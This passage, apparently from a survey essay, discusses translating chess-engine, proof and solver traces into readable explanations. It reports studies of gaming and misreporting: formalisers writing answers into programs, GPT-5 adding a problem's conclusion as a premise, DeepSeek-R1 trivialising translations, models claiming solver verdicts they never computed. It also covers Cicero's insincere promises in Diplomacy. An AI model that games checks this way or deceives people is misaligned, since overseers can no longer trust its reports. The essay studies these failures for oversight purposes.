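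Privacy is a more serious obstacle. A bank may not want to send its customers' details to another company, and the small models it could run on its own computers make the most errors. Extra training might help. A longer paper with the same short title, *Rule2Text* (2025), reports that open models covered much more of a rule's content after training on examples. Their explanations also became closer in meaning to the reference texts, but this is weaker evidence, since an explanation that reverses a direction can still be very similar to a correct one.

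These results may underestimate what the best models can now do. Lera-Leri and colleagues chose GPT-4o because it led a public ranking in March 2025, and the strongest model in the first rule study was Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even the letters from October 2026 came from models that were no longer the most capable. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

Those models would probably make very few mistakes in a letter with three reasons, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 already made few. Tests on arguments with 20 or more conditions, and on data with many patterns that contradict common sense, would be more informative. Group differences would need a separate test, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model on directions but also wrote most of the disclaimers about race and gender.

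## What if the reasoner's steps make no sense to a person?

A patient reader could follow the traces behind the loan letters and the degree plans. Other traces, such as chess engine records and formal proofs, are accurate and complete but contain nothing that a person would call a reason. To explain them, a renderer has to add ideas that the traces lack.

### A score is not a reason

A chess engine tries out moves and successive replies, and scores the positions it reaches in hundredths of a pawn. The full record is a tree that can contain millions of positions. People usually see only the *principal variation*, the line in which both sides play their best moves, and its score.

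Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, print an example in which the two sides have equal material. The engine's best move for White is a pawn to g4. Black takes the pawn, White pushes another to h5, Black takes that too, and White moves a bishop to h6. The score at the end is +0.73 pawns for White. Moving the bishop to h6 straight away scores +0.46. A standard formula turns these scores into chances of winning:

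chance of winning = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × score in hundredths of a pawn))

This gives 56.7% for the pawn move and 54.2% for the bishop move.

White gives up two pawns in this line and still comes out ahead. A chess teacher would probably explain that the exchanges clear the h-file of pawns, so White's rook can join an attack on the black king. A program could confirm from the moves that the file has no pawns, but nothing in the tree connects the open file with the score.

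Formal proofs are hard to read for a different reason. Nothing in the code distinguishes the few steps that contain the main idea from the many routine ones. A written proof that the sum of two even numbers is even needs only a few lines: if a = r + r and b = s + s, then a + b = (r + s) + (r + s), which is even. The Lean version in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara, 2025) has six commands, two of which only move brackets and reorder sums. Serious proofs can have thousands of such steps.

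The chess teacher's sentence counts as an addition under the rule that an explanation may contain only what follows from the trace by logic and arithmetic. But a text without additions would just repeat the moves and the score. Once an explanation adds something, comparing it with the trace can't settle whether it is right. The h-file could be empty while White's advantage comes from something else. The empty h-file could also be the real reason the move is good, even if the engine never used any such idea.

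### Supplying the concepts

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, took the missing concepts, such as king safety, from chess engines. Their method has four steps:

1. Stockfish 8, an older engine with hand-written scores for such concepts, rates 200,000 positions on each concept.
2. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on a neural network, processes the 10,000 highest-scoring and the 10,000 lowest-scoring positions, and the researchers record its internal states.
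3. A program fits a flat boundary that best separates the two groups of states. The further a new position lies on the high side of the boundary, the higher its score for that concept.
4. To explain a move, the system compares the scores before and after it. GPT-4o receives the concepts that changed most, the engine's evaluation, and a list of all attacks on the opponent's pieces.

Five players, all rated above 1500 on Chess.com, then judged comments on 50 moves.

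| | GPT-4o alone | With the engine's evaluation | With the evaluation and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Completeness (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Error rate: illegal moves or missing pieces | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Error rate: immediate advantage | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Error rate: long-term advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Error rate: overall judgement of the move | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

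Comments people posted on a chess forum scored 0.62 for correctness and 0.30 for completeness, though they were only about half as long. The judges agreed fairly well about correctness but much less about completeness, so the correctness scores are more reliable.

With the concepts, GPT-4o was about as accurate as the forum. But it improved only on errors about pieces, legal moves and immediate gains. Errors about long-term advantage didn't fall, although king safety is largely a long-term matter. One likely cause is that the system picks the concepts that a move changes most, and these may not be what makes the move good. For example, a move that wins a rook can also weaken a king's defences, and a comment about the king wouldn't explain why the move is good.

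### Checking a comment one claim at a time

Unlike most explanations, chess comments can be tested with an engine. In the method of Kim, Sheng and colleagues, a language model splits a comment into single claims and checks each one with 18 tools. Some tools list the squares a piece attacks, others play out a line of moves, and others call Stockfish for a score.

One comment claimed that moving the queen to e4 centralised it, attacked the bishop on b4 and prepared an invasion along the e-file. The tools confirmed that the queen was now in the centre, but it did not attack b4, and a black pawn on e5 blocked the file. A language model judging the comment without tools could easily have accepted all three claims, because they sound like ordinary chess commentary.

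By this measure, 20.1% of the claims made by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were correct. Training on about 5,000 human annotations raised the figure to 33.7%. It reached 50.7% when the researchers first trained the model to predict the best move, the legal moves and the position after a move. These figures come from only 50 test positions.

The tools can verify that a claim is true of the board, but that doesn't show that the claim explains the move. "Qe4 centralizes the queen" would pass whether the move was brilliant or a blunder. A stricter check would also apply each claim to the alternatives. If the engine rejected another queen move that also centralizes the queen, then centralizing the queen can't be the whole reason for preferring Qe4.

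### Reading the engine's internal state

In all of these systems, the language model learns about the engine's evaluation through text. Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, measured how much this limits the model. They trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model in the same way, with the same chess engine. Both copies received text listing the engine's top moves with their probabilities and values. One copy also received 32 lists of numbers computed from the engine's internal state.

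Twelve skilled players compared the two copies' commentaries and preferred those from the copy with the extra numbers in 72.2% of 180 judgements. The two copies' ratings differed more for insight (1.7 points) than for accuracy (1.1 points). The researchers conclude that text can convey what is happening on the board but loses much of why a move is strong, a loss they call "verbalization debt". The method also predicted human moves in Go about ten percentage points better than the text-only version, but that test involved no commentary.

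The text in this comparison was only a short list of moves and values, so a richer text that included concepts might have closed some of the gap. The extra insight in the better commentary is also hard to check, because it comes from the 32 lists of numbers, which nobody can read.

In October, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen built a system called QUEEN on the same idea (*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, 2026). It joins SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model, to a version of Leela that plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. Connecting layers let the language model use Leela's internal states as it writes each word.

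The researchers first trained only these connections, and new symbols for the squares and pieces, using questions that a program could answer. Some were simple, such as which pieces stand on the g-file. Others were about the position after up to eight moves. They then trained the model on explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to teach it the format. At this point it played at 1782 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength. A version that received the board as text instead of Leela's states reached only 514.

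Most of the later improvement came from a loop:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It writes a separate explanation of the position after each of those moves.
3. Another language model merges the three texts into one explanation of the original position, including why one move is best and what is wrong with the others. Its instructions forbid it to add anything new.
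4. A program finds the first point where the line of play in the merged text departs from the model's original line. It discards the text if the new move is illegal or if Stockfish rates it as worse.
5. The researchers retrain the model on the texts that remain.

The loop compresses a search into prose and trains the model to write that prose without searching. After seven rounds, QUEEN's rating was 2697, close to the median for grandmasters on Lichess (2730) and above the ratings of Gemini 3.1 Pro (2201) and GPT-5.6 Sol (2071).

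The wording improved much less than the play. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly and describing accurately what each move does. It gave its own explanations 3.61, which may be a little generous. Most of this weakness comes from the loop, because Stockfish filters out bad moves in every round but nothing filters out a sentence that calls something a fork when it isn't one. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can pass from the separate explanations into the merged one, and from there into the next version of the model.

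### Is QUEEN still a translator?

QUEEN's language model chooses the move itself instead of explaining Leela's choice. In a test of 1,000 positions that each had at least five moves of nearly equal quality, QUEEN picked a different move from Leela in 53.8% of positions, and in 14.7% its move was not among Leela's top five.

Bhaskar and colleagues regard QUEEN's disagreements with Leela as a good result. They were worried that QUEEN might copy Leela's move and attach an explanation afterwards, and the disagreements suggest that it doesn't. But disagreement is easiest when there are five good moves to choose from, so the figure would probably be lower in positions with only one. Even a model that picks its own move can make up the reasons afterwards. In the shortened example that the researchers print, the text names the best move before it gives any reasons.

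A translator should copy the reasoner's move. QUEEN is better described as a chess player that comments on its own play. As with a chain of thought, there is no separate trace to check its comments against. If QUEEN were given the move in advance, the reasoner would choose the move and QUEEN would explain it, although the reasons would still be the language model's own.

Readers can at least test QUEEN's predictions with an engine. Its recommended move was sound in 97.1% of ordinary positions, meaning that it reduced the player's winning chances by less than ten percentage points. The full line it predicted was free of mistakes in only 66.6%. The recommended move is therefore usually safe to play, but about a third of the lines a player might study to learn why it works contain a bad move.

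### Information in the model but missing from the text

QUEEN's training questions ensure that facts about the board reach the language model. That doesn't guarantee that the model will report them correctly. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, studied this gap with much smaller models. Each training example had a problem, a short explanation and a claim that a program could verify. The researchers trained the models to minimise

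L = L_LM + λ_claim L_claim + λ_cons L_cons

Here L_LM measures errors in predicting the text and L_claim measures errors in the claim. L_cons measures how badly a simple classifier predicts the verifier's result from the model's internal states during the explanation. The λs are weights.

The extra term worked as intended. The classifier's predictions of whether Lean would accept a proof were 100% accurate with the term and 51% accurate without it. For Go positions, the classifier predicted which of ten bands the winning chances fell in, according to KataGo, a strong Go engine. These predictions were 81.1% accurate with the term and 25.1% accurate without it.

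The classifier that read the explanations got a perfect score because of their wording, not because it had assessed the proofs themselves. The researchers had supplied these explanations, which normally agreed with Lean. In one test, they paired correct proofs with explanations of why a proof fails, and the classifier predicted failure even though Lean accepted the proofs.

The unfaithful text appeared in another experiment, on computer code. The model correctly labelled the running time of a standard sorting program as proportional to n², where n is the length of the list. But the model's prose described a program that "computes the sum of a list with a single pass", with a running time proportional to n. The prose gave the right running time in about 18% of the examples the researchers reviewed, while guessing at random among the three options would have been right 33% of the time.

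The researchers deliberately trained this model on mismatched explanations, so the 18% doesn't show how an ordinary model would behave. The more useful finding is that raising the extra term's weight from 1 to 10,000 did not improve the prose, because the term trains the internal states and only L_LM trains the words. Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest rewarding the model directly when a verifier confirms what it writes. In chess, the tools that test single claims could supply that reward, though the model might then learn to make only claims that are easy to confirm but explain little.

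### What a proof checker certifies

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later came the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which certifies four things:

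- The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis correctly.
- The code compiles.
- The code proves exactly that statement.
- Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

Two of the checking programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Their approval is about as strong as a certificate can get, but it contains no explanation. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, also distinguishes establishing the statement from explaining the proof.

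Alpöge published no readable version of the proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted he was joking and that it was really 60,000. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

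De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, so the Lean code doesn't qualify as one. This definition seems too strict, because the theorem is established whether or not anyone understands why it is true. But they are right that the Lean code leaves a large part of a mathematician's work undone.

Adding readable prose to a Lean proof doesn't solve the problem, because Lean doesn't check the prose. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors are non-negative, which fails at x = 0, where x − 1 is −1. They told the model to write this argument in Lean, but it used the correct factorisation,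 (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead. Lean accepted the result, although the written proof was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments. The theorem stands, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They say its arguments need the same scrutiny as any other paper's, because the Lean code proves the theorem differently.

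They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This result concerns the worst case, and particular mismatches can be much easier to find. When they directed GPT-6 Astra Ultra to the estimate with the extra derivative, it found the discrepancy in under four minutes.

### Turning Lean into readable mathematics

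Hattrori and colleagues write the prose from the Lean code. They first have a language model describe every theorem and definition in Lean's main library in plain words, much like the glossary in the Vadalog pipeline. Each type of Lean command has templates, such as "By using [theorems], [goalsBefore] becomes [goalsAfter]", and GPT-4.1 mini fills in the slots. Finally, the model summarises the steps from the bottom up. In the proof about even numbers, it first summarises the three commands that establish a + b = (r + s) + (r + s), then uses that summary in the summary of the whole proof.

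One of the researchers checked 1,242 step descriptions from 38 proofs. More than 80% were correct with the templates, compared with about half without them. The proofs average about 33 steps, so at 80% a typical proof would have six or seven faulty descriptions before the summarising began. The templates helped by reducing faults such as missing information and leftover code, but they also increased the share of steps with false content.

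The test was also easier because the researchers had written the Lean proofs to follow a textbook's structure. Formal proofs often have a very different structure. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) notes that they commonly split a problem into many cases and check each one, and that Lean can settle an equation by direct calculation where a person would look for a simplification. A faithful rendering of such a proof would be a long list of cases with no underlying idea to explain.

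In mathematics, the most useful text may be one that departs from the trace. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on the value of giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". A model that replaced a thousand cases with one neat argument would help readers, even though it would fail a test of rendering fidelity. But the certificate for the original proof wouldn't cover the new argument, so someone would have to formalise that too.

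Other researchers try to make the prose and the code follow the same reasoning. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) splits written proofs from Euclid's *Elements* into segments before formalising them, so that the Lean proof reaches its conclusion in the same way as the text. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) has Claude write a Lean proof that follows the written one, then has GPT-5.1 link each written step to the matching code. Readers can see which steps depend on which, and can try out a step with actual numbers. But a language model still makes the links, so a sentence can be linked to code that proves something slightly different.

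*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is already a guide of this kind. It divides the argument into 14 components, links them to the Lean source, and marks what a program has checked. The hardest component is an estimate about prime numbers. The guide's author wrote a separate Lean statement that this estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, and two checking programs accepted it. A reader can therefore trust this implication, one of the main claims in the explanation, without following the other 17 million lines, as long as the guide's sentence and the Lean statement mean the same thing.

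## Where in the system is the decision made?

EGTech's gain of $6.90 depends on the kind of reasoner used, as well as on three rules and five facts. Vadalog takes the missing record of a closure at time 1 to mean that there was no closure, so the market accepts the order. A theorem prover for classical logic would treat the closure as unknown. It could not prove from the same rules and facts that the market accepted the order, so there would be no gain to explain. Whoever picked the program therefore decided how to treat the missing record, and that choice would not appear among either program's steps.

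### Seven places to look

A text can match its trace perfectly and still leave readers unsure who decided the matter, because the trace covers only the reasoner's part. A person or a program can fix the outcome at any of these points:

| Choice | Example | Does the trace record it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | A lender refuses anyone with a risk of 25% or more | It records which rule applied, but rarely who wrote it or why |
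| The formal version of the question | "Every student read a book" becomes "there is one book that every student read" | It records the formula, but not the other readings |
| The facts admitted | The system counts a market with no recorded closure as open | It records the facts used, but often not their source, or which facts someone left out |
| The engine and its task | "What will I pay?" becomes "What is the least I could pay?" | Rarely |
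| One of several valid proofs or answers | A bankruptcy and a debt each justify a refusal, and the engine finds the bankruptcy first | It records only the one the engine found |
| Retries and abstentions | The system translates a question ten times and takes a vote | Only if another program logs every attempt |
| The emphasis of the text | A letter opens with the length of the loan | No, because the renderer starts after the trace is complete |

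Most of these choices happen outside the reasoner, so a more detailed trace would not capture them. A log of the whole system could capture them if it stored the user's words, every formal version of them, the source of each fact and any failed attempts.

The choice of task can change an answer as much as the rules can. *VERUS-LM* (Callewaert, Vandevelde and Vennekens, 2025) describes a system in which a small language model sorts each question into one of eight tasks, such as finding the best value or explaining why something holds. In the paper's car insurance example, the premium is 1% of the car's value times a risk factor, which is 1.03 for a sedan and 1.15 for a truck. Someone who asks about the premium for a $20,000 truck should be told $230. If the system mistakes this for a request to minimise the premium, the engine could choose the type of car with the lowest risk and correctly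 calculate $206, the premium for a sedan of the same value.

Rules can also allow more than one answer. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy puzzle in which Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. Ann must take chair 1, but Bob and Cy can take the other two chairs in either order. If a solver returns the first seating it finds, its search order determines which one that is. This doesn't matter in a puzzle, but it might if the program were allocating night shifts, because the constraints alone would not explain why Bob got the worse shift.

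### Turning a question into a formula

Three systems from 2023 set the pattern for using a language model as a formaliser. In Logic-LM, the model writes the problem in one of several formal languages for a solver, and corrects what it wrote if the solver returns an error. LINC translates the problem into logic several times, runs a prover on each version and takes a majority vote. In Faithful Chain-of-Thought, the model writes its reasoning as a program, which separate software runs.

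Chen (2025) reports in *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* that syntax errors and infinite loops accounted for 52.9% of the mistakes that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, made on a set of yes-or-no questions in the Faithful Chain-of-Thought study. Chen built a similar system from small open models and blocked any output that would break the grammar of the formal language. The share of questions without an answer fell from 17.8% to 1.5%, but accuracy rose only from 48.5% to 54.5%. One of these models scored 60.6% when it reasoned in ordinary language.

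Chen blames the translation, since the solver makes no mistakes and both methods start from facts the model recalls. In some cases the model wrote "1519" in one premise and "16th century" in another, and the solver could not compare them. Translation may not explain the whole gap, though, because a model reasoning in words can also reach the right answer from facts that don't support it.

Newer models write valid formulas far more often, but their accuracy still depends on the kind of text. *Prove What You Can* compares two methods across five recent models. In one, the model translates the whole problem into formulas and a prover decides the answer. In the other, the model reasons in words and answers by itself.

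| Test | Translation and prover | Model by itself |
|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 100% | 99.5% |
| ProofWriter | 97.2% | 87.0% |
| FOLIO | 77.5% | 80.9% |
| ProverQA | 71.5% | 65.0% |

Translation does very well on ProofWriter, where computer programs generated the sentences. On FOLIO, where experts wrote the problems in more natural language, the prover's advantage disappears. One cause of error is the phrase "either … or", which can allow both options or only one. Choosing the wrong meaning can make the premises contradict each other, and a classical prover can prove anything from a contradiction.

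Contracts are even harder. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) gave models a clause from a non-disclosure agreement and a statement. The models translated both into code for a solver, which determined whether the statement followed from the clause, contradicted it or did neither. The models had up to three attempts to repair code that failed.

| Model | Wrong results | No usable code |
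|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.5% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.7% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.7% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 28.7% |

Always answering "neither" would have been wrong 52% of the time, and three of the five models did about as badly or worse. *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of translating mathematical reasoning into Lean, also counts a missing translation as unfaithful, though someone relying on a contract would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

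Some of these errors came from invented premises. One clause required the parties to return materials on request, and the model added permissions and obligations that weren't in the clause. But a formaliser that adds nothing also has problems, because contracts depend on unwritten assumptions. For example, one clause covers information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most readers would assume that speech is a form of disclosure, but the clause doesn't state this, so under Wang and colleagues' strict labels it doesn't imply that confidential information may include something said aloud.

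When the researchers relabelled 400 examples by this standard, 71 changed from "follows" to "neither". Two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels. Part of the error rate therefore reflects disagreement about which assumptions are allowed, and a formaliser that adds or omits an assumption is deciding a legal question. Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its verdict, and letting a lawyer accept or reject them. This seems right to me, because a person makes the choice and there is a record of it.

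Retries can hide similar choices. Suppose a system translates a clause ten times, and six versions lead to "follows" and four to "neither". Even if the prover makes no mistakes, the vote decides the answer, and a reader who sees only a winning proof won't learn that the vote was close. Callewaert and colleagues' system also checks whether the translated rules contradict one another. If they do, it treats the contradiction as the model's mistake and prompts the model to try again. That will usually be correct, but sometimes a company's own rules conflict, and a rewrite could remove the conflict without anyone at the company hearing about it.

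### When the formaliser writes in the answer

A formaliser can also solve the problem itself and put the answer into the program. For the seating puzzle, it could write a program that only prints "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3". The output would be correct and would come from running a formal program, but the program would have done no reasoning.

Amonkar and colleagues had three open models write 2,000 programs for scheduling meetings, planning visits to friends, solving logic puzzles and stacking blocks. They told the models to leave the solving to the program, but 85% of the chains of thought contained some solving. In 163 (9%) of the 1,791 programs that ran, at least part of the answer came from the chain of thought.

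| What the program did with the model's answer | Programs | Correct when the model's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Printed it without computing it | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Fixed part of it and searched for the rest | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Arranged the search to arrive at it | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Searched independently | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

Only 47 of the programs (2.6%) had the answer fully written in, and 40 of those came from one model on one task. Testing a program's output can't reveal them, and all 26 that printed a correct answer passed. A trace wouldn't help much either, as it would show a program that ran without errors, so someone has to read the program to find the written-in answer.

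An independent search offers limited protection. Of the 84 independent programs in the table's last column, 37 printed the same wrong answer as the chain of thought. They apparently had not copied it, so the most likely explanation is that the model misunderstood the problem in the same way both times.

Warnings in the prompt only partly worked. With either of two warnings, the number of programs with a whole itinerary written in fell from 40 to one or none. But for the same model and task, the number with part of the answer written in rose from 11 to 15 with one warning and fell to 7 with the other. Some programs, for example, still visited friends in an order the model had already chosen.

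Hiding the values worked much better. The researchers replaced names, times and places with labels such as "Person1" and "T1". The program received the real values only when it ran, so the model couldn't write in a meeting time it had never seen. This removed 97% of the solving from the chains of thought without lowering accuracy. Moxia's input is only a problem type and a few numbers, which also leaves little room to include an answer. Hiding the values works only when they can be separated from the structure of the problem, as they can in a calendar but often can't in a contract.

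In mathematics, the formaliser may have to guess an answer before there is anything to prove. Suppose the problem is to find the largest number with some property. A model that guesses 12 can write the theorem "the largest such number is 12" and pass it to a prover. *Sage* (2026) argues that a formaliser without access to the solution should instead write "there is a number x such that …", and reports reducing leaked answers to 2.7%. But a prover can sometimes show that such a number exists without finding it.

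On logic problems, a model can take an even easier shortcut by adding the conclusion to the premises. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems. They found no systematic cheating when a model wrote the translation and the proof together. They also told the models which answer to prove, running each problem once for "true" and once for "false". A model that could not prove the requested answer usually reported failure.

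The results changed when the researchers split the job in two. The model first translated the problem, and then had to prove the result without altering the translation. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of about 900 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers analysed, the added premise stated the conclusion. GPT-5 tended to add premises after earlier proof attempts had failed, which is a reason to limit retries. A program can easily detect these additions by comparing the premises before and after.

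DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered its translation, but its mistakes were harder to find because they were in the translation from the start. In one problem, a premise stated where someone had won, and the question was about the event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, after noting in its chain of thought that this "would make the theorem trivial". This made the premise identical to the conclusion, so the proof succeeded. GPT-5 translated the two as different statements, could not find a proof, and added the conclusion as a premise. It still answered "uncertain", apparently because it treated the added premise as illegitimate.

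In another case, DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. The language model that checked the translations missed the change, although it appeared in the chain of thought. A log that kept the chain of thought would have given a human reviewer a chance to notice the change.

### A valid proof from a language model's facts

A language model can determine the outcome even when someone else has written the rules and the reasoner does all the logic. In Allen and colleagues' system, the reasoner handles every "and", "or", "not" and "all", while a language model judges only basic facts, such as whether Valium is addictive. The system prompts the model three times to verify each claim and three times to refute it, then stores the majority answers for later use.

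Allen and colleagues prove that this arrangement is sound:

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ⊨ φ

Here Γ is the set of starting statements and φ is the conclusion. Γ ⊢ φ means that the reasoner can prove φ from Γ. Γ ⊨ φ means that φ is true whenever everything in Γ is true, with the language model's judgements serving as the basic facts. Soundness follows because any set of judgements by the model matches some ordinary assignment of truth values, so an existing soundness theorem for the logic applies. The judgements must stay the same during the proof, which is why the system stores them, but they don't have to be right. Allen and colleagues note that a badly worded fact can make the model less accurate without affecting soundness.

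Suppose a clinic has a rule that doctors may renew a sedative by phone if it is not addictive. The reasoner can prove that a doctor may renew Valium, a sedative, by phone only if the language model classifies it as not addictive. The clinic wrote the rule and the reasoner applies it correctly, but the language model's classification determines whether the doctor may renew the prescription by phone. In the trace, that classification would look like any other fact unless the system labelled its source.

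In a test on medicines, the researchers planted false rules, including one that drugs of Valium's type are not addictive, to find out whether GPT-4o would object to the conclusions. It contradicted 92 of the conclusions, including the false claim that Valium is not addictive. The system keeps both the conclusion and the objection and flags the conflict, so a person can decide which to believe. A language model seems safer as a check on facts from another source than as the only source.

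The models were mediocre judges of general knowledge. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick averaged macro F1 scores of about 0.70 on one set of questions and 0.74 on another, where 1 is perfect. These scores exclude the roughly 41% of claims on which the models gave no clear judgement. Newer models would probably do better, but errors add up, as they do in long explanations. If a proof needs five facts and a model judges each correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all five right only 59% of the time.

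The choice of model also affects the decision. On one set of questions, GPT models both verified and refuted the same claim 59% of the time, compared with 20% for Claude models. Two hospitals with identical rules could therefore reach different conclusions if they used different models.

### Reversing the verdict

One way to find out which component makes the decision is to change one component's output and see whether the final answer changes. In a hypothetical test, a researcher could reverse the reasoner's verdicts on 100 yes-or-no questions, keep everything else the same, and let the system finish. If the final answer follows the reversed verdict in 97 cases, the verdict controls what users read. If it follows in only 40, the language model is ignoring or overriding the verdict in the other 60.

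As with altered traces, the reversal is necessary because the model and the reasoner would otherwise usually agree. Some of the questions should have obvious answers, because a model is probably most likely to overrule a verdict that contradicts what it learned in training.

This test can't detect an answer that the formaliser wrote into the program, because the final answer would still follow the reversed verdict even though the reasoner hadn't worked out the original one. To find those cases, a tester can change the data and run the same program again. If a friend is now free at four instead of two, a program that merely prints a stored answer will still print the old time.

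A system can be accurate even when the prover decides few of its answers. In the main design in *Prove What You Can*, a language model proposes a proof and an answer, and a prover checks the steps. The prover may change the answer only if the model answered "uncertain". On FOLIO, it changed 6.9% of the answers, so reversing its verdicts would affect very few of them. The system still got 88.4% right, compared with 77.5% when the prover decided every answer. Letting the prover overrule confident answers made the results slightly worse.

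This design is good for accuracy, but the system is a language model that uses a prover as a tool. Most of its final answers come with no proof, so a company that needs certificates should not buy it just because the brochure mentions a theorem prover.

Sometimes the language model decides without the reasoner. Wang and colleagues also asked each model to classify the contract statements as if it had run the solver on its own formulas. The models often gave a definite result, "follows" or "contradicts", when the real solver returned "neither". This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% excluding cases where Qwen's code was unusable).

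The models' own answers were more accurate than the solver's. Claude got 83.0% right by itself and 74.5% with the real solver, so someone who only wants the best guess might reasonably prefer the model. But a reader who believes that a solver produced the result is misled about what made the decision, and may trust it for the wrong reason. Huang and Deng recommend having the program run the solver and print its verdict, which avoids this problem.

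A simple calculation shows where to expect the errors. Suppose the formaliser is right 90% of the time, the solver is always right, and the renderer is right 98% of the time. If all three must be right, the whole system succeeds at a rate of

0.90 × 1.00 × 0.98 = 0.88

Of the 12 failures per 100 questions, 10 come from the formaliser and about 2 from the renderer. A certificate for the solver's verdict would prevent none of them. Halving the formaliser's errors would raise the overall success rate to 93%. The calculation assumes that a wrong formula always leads to a wrong answer. This is slightly pessimistic, because with only two possible answers a wrong formula will sometimes give the right one.

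### Cicero's promises

In the board game *Diplomacy*, seven players negotiate before moving their pieces, and no agreement is binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Meta's program Cicero, the first AI to play the game at a human level. A planner predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves, and a language model then wrote messages to further those plans. The planner made the decisions, but the conversation could influence them because the planner based its predictions partly on the other players' messages.

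Cicero's developers described it as trained to be "largely honest and helpful". They had trained the language model to write messages that matched the moves Cicero expected to make. *AI Deception* (2023) disputes the description, arguing that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and must then be kept. It gives examples of Cicero failing to meet both requirements. In one, Cicero was playing as France and made a commitment that the paper says it never intended to keep.

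Cicero can break a promise because of a fault in either its renderer or its planner. If it promises one move when the planner has already chosen another, the renderer is at fault, and checking the message against the plan could catch the error. If the message matches the plan but the planner later finds a better move, the renderer worked correctly and the promise still turns out to be false. Checking messages against the current plan won't prevent that. A planner that chooses the best move each turn will drop a promised move whenever another scores higher, unless its designers lower the scores of moves that break promises.

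Cicero could also give reasons for its betrayals. As Austria, it broke an agreement by attacking Russia, then explained that it had expected Russia to betray it. That may be true, since the planner did predict other players' moves, or the language model may have produced an excuse that *Diplomacy* players often make. The message alone is not enough to tell which, so someone would need to check the planner's prediction from the moment of the attack.

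*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) later confirmed that Cicero can win most of its games, but concluded that it had not mastered communication and persuasion. The paper listed consistency between messages and moves among the things still needed. Cicero's success therefore probably owed more to its planner than to its messages to the other players.

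## Does a readable explanation help people oversee the decision?

To oversee a decision, someone has to notice when it is wrong and be able to get it changed. A separate reasoner should make this easier because it leaves a trace to inspect. But most people affected by a decision see only the written explanation, so oversight depends heavily on how they read it.

### What people can do with a trace

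An auditor who has the trace can rerun the three trading rules on EGTech's five facts, which should give the same $6.90 gain, and can change a price to see how the gain depends on it. This tests the reasoner but not the text. If the renderer had written $9.60, the rerun would still give $6.90, and the auditor would find the error only by comparing the text with that result.

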